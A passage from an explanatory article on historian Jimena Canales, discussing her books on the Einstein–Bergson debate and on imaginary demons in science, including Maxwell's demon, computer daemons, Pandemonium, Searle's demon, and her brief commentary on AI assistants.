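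Einstein thought of resigning almost at once because of anti-German feeling among the members, and he missed the first meeting. He resigned in 1923, after French troops occupied the Ruhr, and criticised the commission publicly. The British classicist Gilbert Murray persuaded him to return in 1924. France then offered to pay for an institute in Paris, and Bergson accepted, promising that it would be completely international. Einstein suspected that it would serve French interests. He criticised the commission again in August 1925, and Bergson resigned, citing illness. The commission held its last session in July 1939.

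Canales links the two quarrels partly through a letter from Einstein to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, Einstein explained that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the League, then wrote that Bergson had made serious blunders about relativity, adding "may God forgive him". She also quotes a letter to Marie Curie in which Einstein wrote that thinking his own countrymen superior would hardly be consistent with the theory of relativity.

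Neither letter shows that one quarrel caused the other. The first moves from one piece of news to the next, and the second reads like a joke. The Ruhr, the exclusion of German scientists from international bodies and the French money are enough to explain Einstein's conduct on the commission. Canales has better evidence that people around the two men followed the disputes as one story. The philosopher Isaak Benrubi went to the July 1924 meeting in Geneva because both men would be there, and during a break he asked Einstein about Bergson's book. Einstein said that Bergson had made a mistake in physics, but that he would not continue the fight unless Bergson provoked him.

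Canales also sees a deeper likeness between the disputes, in that both were about how to deal with disagreement. She suggests that the twins, once back on Earth, might have to negotiate a common time, as France, Germany and Britain did when they argued over whose time would prevail. The twins could negotiate which calendar to use, but not how many years each had lived.

### Science and the humanities

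Her broadest claim is that the debate helped to divide science from the humanities. She places it at the start of a period when philosophy lost standing as science gained it, and sees it as a dispute over who had the authority to speak about nature. Martin Heidegger, Alfred North Whitehead, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and many others took up the dispute. In 1997 Alan Sokal, whose hoax had unsettled Canales's department at Harvard, and his fellow physicist Jean Bricmont traced the "science wars" of the 1990s back to the debate. She also compares the two men's later honours. Bergson won the 1927 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the speaker at the ceremony praised his philosophy as a kind of poem, while a 1949 volume honoured Einstein as a "Philosopher-Scientist".

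Universities had been separating the two fields for about a century by 1922, so the debate can't have started the division. Bergson's decline also had other causes, including his illness and his withdrawal from public life after 1925. Dougherty, in *A Book Review . . . A Restricted Notion Of Reality*, complains that Canales exaggerates the professional standing of both men, which makes their meeting look more decisive than it was. Savitt discusses her narrower suggestion that the debate was one source of the rift between continental philosophy and the more science-minded analytic philosophy. If so, he says, the rift has a "spurious origin", because it grew out of a mistake that Bergson didn't need to make.

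That criticism does not undermine her history, since a misunderstanding can still divide people. She told the University of Illinois that it was a story of "misunderstanding and mistrust". She has good evidence that the debate gave later writers on both sides a convenient example of what was wrong with the other, but much weaker evidence that the two fields would have been closer without it.

### Reception

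General reviewers mostly liked the book. In the London Review of Books, the novelist John Banville called it "extraordinarily rich and wide-ranging", according to the publisher's page at De Gruyter Brill, and The Marginalian listed it among the best science books of 2015. The most serious criticism has been about the physics, chiefly from philosophers who are willing to defend Bergson's concept of duration but not his answer to the twin paradox. The book has also been published in Spanish as *El físico y el filósofo*.

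Canales wrote about Einstein again in *Simply Einstein* (2021), a short introduction for general readers. She had already discussed him in *Bedeviled*, her history of the imaginary beings that scientists use to test their theories.

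## Bedeviled: imaginary demons in science, and her views on AI

*Bedeviled* (2020) follows scientists from the seventeenth century to the present who reasoned using demons, imaginary beings whose powers test or seem to break a law of nature. In an undated video for the website Big Think, Canales said that scientists invent demons when they meet something they don't understand and want to find a hole in their theories. The demons tend to be very fast, very big or very small, and they need not be evil. Her larger claim is that they also shaped technology, because people went on to build machines with some of the demons' powers.

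### Laplace's and Maxwell's demons

In a 1773 paper, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the state of every particle in the universe at one instant. He returned to the idea in an 1814 book on probability. The intelligence could use Newton's laws to calculate where every particle had been and would be. Anyone can do the same for a ball rolling along a track at a steady 3 metres per second. If the ball is now at the 10-metre mark, it was at the 1-metre mark three seconds ago and will reach the 40-metre mark in ten seconds.

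The usual objection to Laplace's demon comes from quantum mechanics, which does not allow anyone to know a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. In *El despertar de la razón produce monstruos*, a long review of *Bedeviled*, Heiblum Robles (2021) prefers an objection from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. If the demon measures the particles, its instruments will introduce errors. Suppose an error doubles every second, as errors can in a system very sensitive to its starting state. An error of a billionth of a metre will then exceed a metre after 30 seconds. If the demon can instead perceive any instant directly, it doesn't need to calculate. Heiblum Robles complains that Canales cites Cassirer but makes little use of him.

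The physicist James Clerk Maxwell devised his demon in 1867 to test the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that heat does not flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one. The demon guards a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other.

Suppose both chambers start at 300 kelvin (27°C), and half the molecules in each move at 300 metres per second and half at 500. Temperature is proportional to the average squared speed, which is (300² + 500²) ÷ 2 = 170,000. Once the demon has moved all the slow molecules to the left and all the fast ones to the right, the average is 90,000 on the left and 250,000 on the right, so the temperatures are about 159 kelvin (−114°C) and about 441 kelvin (168°C). The total energy is the same, but the temperature difference could drive an engine.

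As Canales explains, the demon helped physicists see that the second law is statistical. A gas could sort itself by chance, though this is extremely unlikely. Physicists then asked how much energy the demon's work would require. Léon Brillouin argued that the demon would need a lantern to see the molecules. Others, building on Rolf Landauer's work, argued that it would instead need energy to clear its memory, since erasing one bit at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

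In the Big Think video, Canales said that most electronic gadgets use the science of Maxwell's demon. This is only loosely true. Engineers rely on statistical physics, but every gadget needs a power supply, and none extracts work from a gas without using energy.

### Three uses of one word

Canales also writes about daemons, computer programs that run in the background and act without a direct command from the user. A mail daemon, for example, sends a notice when someone has mistyped an email address. Finally, people call a technology demonic to warn others about it. According to Simon Panfilio's report for the student news site Bwog, Canales gave examples in a lecture at Columbia University on 23 March 2022: the Scottish critic Thomas Carlyle wrote of "the steam demon", and Elon Musk described work on artificial intelligence as "summoning the demon". Musk's phrase comes from religion rather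 than from Maxwell, and it isn't used to test a law of nature.

The link between Maxwell and the computer daemon is much firmer. Fernando Corbató led the programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who adopted the word in about 1963. In a letter reproduced in *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002), he wrote that Maxwell's demon had inspired it, because the demon "worked tirelessly in the background". His colleague Jerome Saltzer confirmed this. According to a rival story, the word comes from the initials of "Disk And Executive Monitor", but Corbató had never heard it. Van Vleck, in *Glossary of Multics acronyms and terms*, says that people usually credit the term to another member of the group, M. J. Bailey. He and Corbató can both be right, since Bailey may have suggested a word that his colleagues liked because of the physics.

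Even so, the programmers took only the name from the demon. Saltzer recalled that the group had already realized that such programs would solve several problems and was "looking for a good label for them". According to The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the first daemon made tape backups of files, a need that did not come from thermodynamics.

A more general problem for the book is that several of its demons were given that name only later. Laplace wrote of an "intelligence", and Canales notes that people began to call it a demon only in the twentieth century. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave Maxwell's being the name, in 1874 by her account. Charles Darwin imagined a being that could select animals for thousands of years as a breeder does for a few, and biologists called it "Darwin's demon" in the 1960s. Heiblum Robles raises the same point about Descartes, whose deceiver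 also became a demon later.

A shared word therefore can't show that these ideas had a shared cause. Canales could reply that later scientists chose the word because they saw a real likeness between the beings. That is good evidence about those later scientists, but not about what motivated Laplace or Darwin.

### From an imagined power to a machine

In Canales's account, a scientist first imagines a being with a power that people lack and that nature seems to forbid. Others then ask how much of that power the laws of nature rule out and how much is merely difficult to achieve. Finally, engineers build what is possible. She holds that imagination is at work throughout research, not just in a flash of inspiration beforehand.

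The third step distinguishes her book from *The Demons of Science* (2016) by the philosopher Friedel Weinert. He treated demons as thought experiments that test whether existing knowledge is consistent and rarely settle anything. According to Heiblum Robles, the word "technology" does not appear in Weinert's book.

Laplace's intelligence and the English engineer Charles Babbage are her main case from the early history of computing. In *El demonio que inspiró la invención de las computadoras*, an essay for the magazine *Letras Libres*, Canales (2023) writes that Laplace's ideas soon reached England, where a translation of his celestial mechanics appeared in 1831. She writes that these ideas inspired Babbage, who quickly tried to build his Difference Engine.

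The dates do not fit. Babbage announced the Difference Engine in 1822, and the British government began paying for it the next year. He could have read Laplace in French before then, but he wanted the machine for the more modest purpose of producing mathematical tables free of human mistakes.

The engine's method was also simple, and it could fill a whole table using only addition and no data about particles. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences grow by 2 each time. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25.

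Canales has better evidence from the later 1830s, when Babbage quoted Laplace's passage in a book that also discussed his machines. He argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could trace every effect of every motion, so that the air was a vast library of everything anyone had ever said. He applied this to a slave ship, the *Adalia*, whose captain had thrown more than 150 captives overboard in 1837 while fleeing the authorities. Even if such a captain escaped human justice, Babbage wrote, the act would leave a permanent trace in the world. Laplace's being did matter to Babbage, but he was writing some fifteen years after he had started to build his machines, and he used it to describe what calculation might one day achieve.

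Mary Somerville, who translated Laplace, tutored the young Ada Lovelace and introduced her to Babbage. Lovelace later published notes on his next, more general machine, the Analytical Engine. She rejected the common impression that it was a thinking being, but Canales writes that Lovelace was still amazed by the prospect of a reasoning machine.

Canales ends the essay by saying that Laplace's demon now lives among us in the form of computers, and that people help its cause whenever they behave predictably, even by entering an appointment in a calendar. In *Jimena Canales. Bedeviled*, a review for the history of science journal *Isis*, Stuart (2023) objects to this habit of writing about demons as if they had goals and feelings. He appreciates the style but thinks it hides the fact that scientists often talk about demons for fun, and that it lets the "actions" of demons overshadow those of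 the scientists. Babbage's case supports his objection, because saying that a demon inspired the computer leaves out the faulty tables and the government's money.

Stuart also finds it hard to see what the demons have in common, and he wished for "a periodic table of demons". The philosopher Robert Crease has since made a start on one. He had been so taken with the book that he and a colleague at Stony Brook University designed a course around demons, as Crease (2022), in *Demons to think with*, explained, and they taught it to almost 100 students in each of the springs of 2025 and 2026. Crease, in *Meet the demons*, sorts scientific demons into four kinds:

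- Some explain a single puzzle, such as where all the pencils go.
- Some have fixed habits that account for a law, such as tiny creatures that cause friction by pushing back.
- Some are placeholders for a thing that physicists expect to find. The physicist David Pines predicted a collective motion of electrons in the 1950s and called it a demon, and researchers found it in 2023.
- Some, like Maxwell's, teach physicists what the laws of nature permit.

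Canales's three steps suit the last kind best. Pines's demon, for instance, breaks no law and needed only a better instrument to reveal it.

Most reviewers were warmer than these objections suggest. Stuart thought Canales had shown convincingly that the history of Western science can be told as a history of demons, which is a safer claim than that demons drove it. Jan Michel wrote in *Science* that the topic was not new but that her perspective was "refreshingly original", according to the extract in ACLS's *Science Magazine Reviews New Book by Jimena Canales*. El Skaf (2022) also reviewed the book, in *Jimena Canales, Bedeviled* (*History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences*). Stuart points out that Canales leaves aside the recent philosophy of thought experiments. The book therefore doesn't explain when an imaginary being gives scientists real knowledge and when it only gives them a vivid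 picture.

### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge studied mathematics at MIT under Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 1958 he presented Pandemonium, a computer model for pattern recognition in which each "demon" is a small routine with one narrow job.

The standard example is reading a letter. Each feature demon looks for one kind of mark and shouts louder the more clearly it finds it. Each letter demon listens for the marks its letter should have. A decision demon then picks the loudest letter demon.

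Suppose the input is a printed R. To use invented numbers, the demon for upright strokes shouts at volume 9, the one for closed loops at 8 and the one for diagonal strokes at 6. In this version, a letter demon adds the volumes for marks its letter has and subtracts those for marks its letter lacks.

| Letter demon | Upright, loop, diagonal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| R | 9 + 8 + 6 | 23 |
| P | 9 + 8 − 6 | 11 |
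| K | 9 − 8 + 6 | 7 |

The decision demon chooses R. Suppose the system is then given a smudged P, whose upright and loop still score 9 and 8 but whose diagonal scores 2. The R demon's total is 19 and the P demon's is only 15, so the system mistakes the P for an R. A trainer could correct this by making the P demon count uprights and loops one and a half times. Its total for the smudged P becomes 13.5 + 12 − 2 = 23.5, which beats 19. Its total for the original R becomes 19.5, still below the R demon's 23, so the system now reads both letters correctly.

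The purpose of the design was to allow adjustments like this. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) argued that a collection of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. He said that he did not claim to have a model that could learn to type just from hearing speech.

Canales is right to give Pandemonium a prominent place. Mind Hacks' *pandemoniums friendly demons* (2021) credits it with inspiring research on neural networks, which led to modern machine learning. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, a textbook site, says its structure turned out to resemble the brain's in some important ways. But the field had other foundations. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt was developing the perceptron, a learning network, in the same years as Selfridge. Selfridge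 used his demons to divide an ordinary human ability, reading letters, into simple jobs, so they had no forbidden power for engineers to copy.

### Searle's demon

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of rules in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer would do and still understands no Chinese. He thought brains can understand because they have the right "causal powers".

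The demon came from the philosopher John Haugeland, in one of the commentaries that the journal printed with Searle's article. Searle (1980) restated the objection in his reply, in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Haugeland imagined a Chinese woman whose neurons are coated so that they cannot fire, and "Searle's demon", which stimulates each neuron as if the one before it had fired. He argued that she would still understand Chinese, even though her neurons had lost their causal powers and the demon, who now had them, knew only English. Searle called the argument "genuinely original" but answered that her neurons kept their powers and "just need some help from the demon".

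A year later, Douglas Hofstadter (1981), in his reflections on *Minds, Brains and Programs*, used "Searle's demon" for the man in the Chinese room and renamed the tiny creature in the brain "Haugeland's demon". He accused Searle of inconsistency. In Haugeland's case Searle listened to the woman and ignored the demon, but in the room he listened only to the man and ignored the Chinese speaker whom the man was simulating. Hofstadter suggested enlarging the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and slowing everything down so that an ordinary man could do the demon's job, which would make the two cases look much alike.

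Searle can answer that the enlarged brain still consists of neurons, while the room contains only paper. But this answer is incomplete until somebody can say which powers of neurons matter, and Searle admitted in 1980 that he did not know how the brain produces mental states.

Crease summarises Searle's demon as one that lives in the brain and "consumes neural synapses", but Haugeland put the demon there, and its job was to keep the brain working. For Canales, the exchange is a good example of scientists and philosophers using a demon to test a claim. It does not illustrate well how a demon can lead to a machine, because computers already existed and the dispute was about how to describe them.

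### What she has said about AI

Canales has made few statements about AI, and most of them are general. In *Siri, Cortana, And Alexa Carry The Marks Of Their Human Makers*, an essay for NPR on 9 January 2018, Canales (2018) asked readers to treat chatbots "with some respect". She described them as lines of code that follow if-then commands and have no feelings, a description that does not suit today's language models, which learn from data. She objected that people inconsistently treat an assistant as human while it is useful and deny it that standing a moment later.

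Her main example was Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It played a psychiatrist, mostly by reflecting users' statements back to them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He was dismayed, and he later wrote a book arguing against taking such programs for more than they were.

Canales sided with the users to some extent. Philosophers keep repeating that simulated conversation is not conversation, she wrote, but something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Eliza is an awkward case for that rule, because it imitated conversation convincingly with a very simple program. She argued more persuasively that no amount of automation removes the mark of a machine's maker or of the user the maker had in mind. For example, somebody at Apple had to decide how Siri would turn down a sexual request.

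In the March 2022 lecture at Columbia, she argued that people usually ask whether they should use a technology only after it has arrived, when the question is "pretty much meaningless because the technology is there". She wanted historians to study things that do not exist yet, so that the ethical debate could start earlier.

This goes too far, since governments have restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and the gases that damage the ozone layer long after they came into wide use. It is also hard to reconcile with her remark in the same lecture that "nobody knows where technology will go". If nobody can foresee what a technology will become, an early debate may be about the wrong thing. Her advice makes most sense as a case for starting the debate early and continuing it, because changes are easier to make before an industry depends on a product.

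The 2023 essay in *Letras Libres* is mostly history. Canales describes guests at Babbage's parties who already worried about machines that could calculate far beyond human ability, and she asks about the limits and dangers of quantitative thinking without giving an answer. In another Big Think video, she hoped that history would show what people should fear in AI and what belongs to an old tradition. History can show that a fear is old, but not that it is groundless, because people may worry about a machine for two centuries before anyone can build it.

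She appears to have published nothing on AI in 2025 or 2026, and she has taken no detailed position on its particular risks or on how governments should regulate it. Her closest comment is a passing remark in the 2018 essay that ethicists were right to be concerned about "sexbots and slaughterbots".
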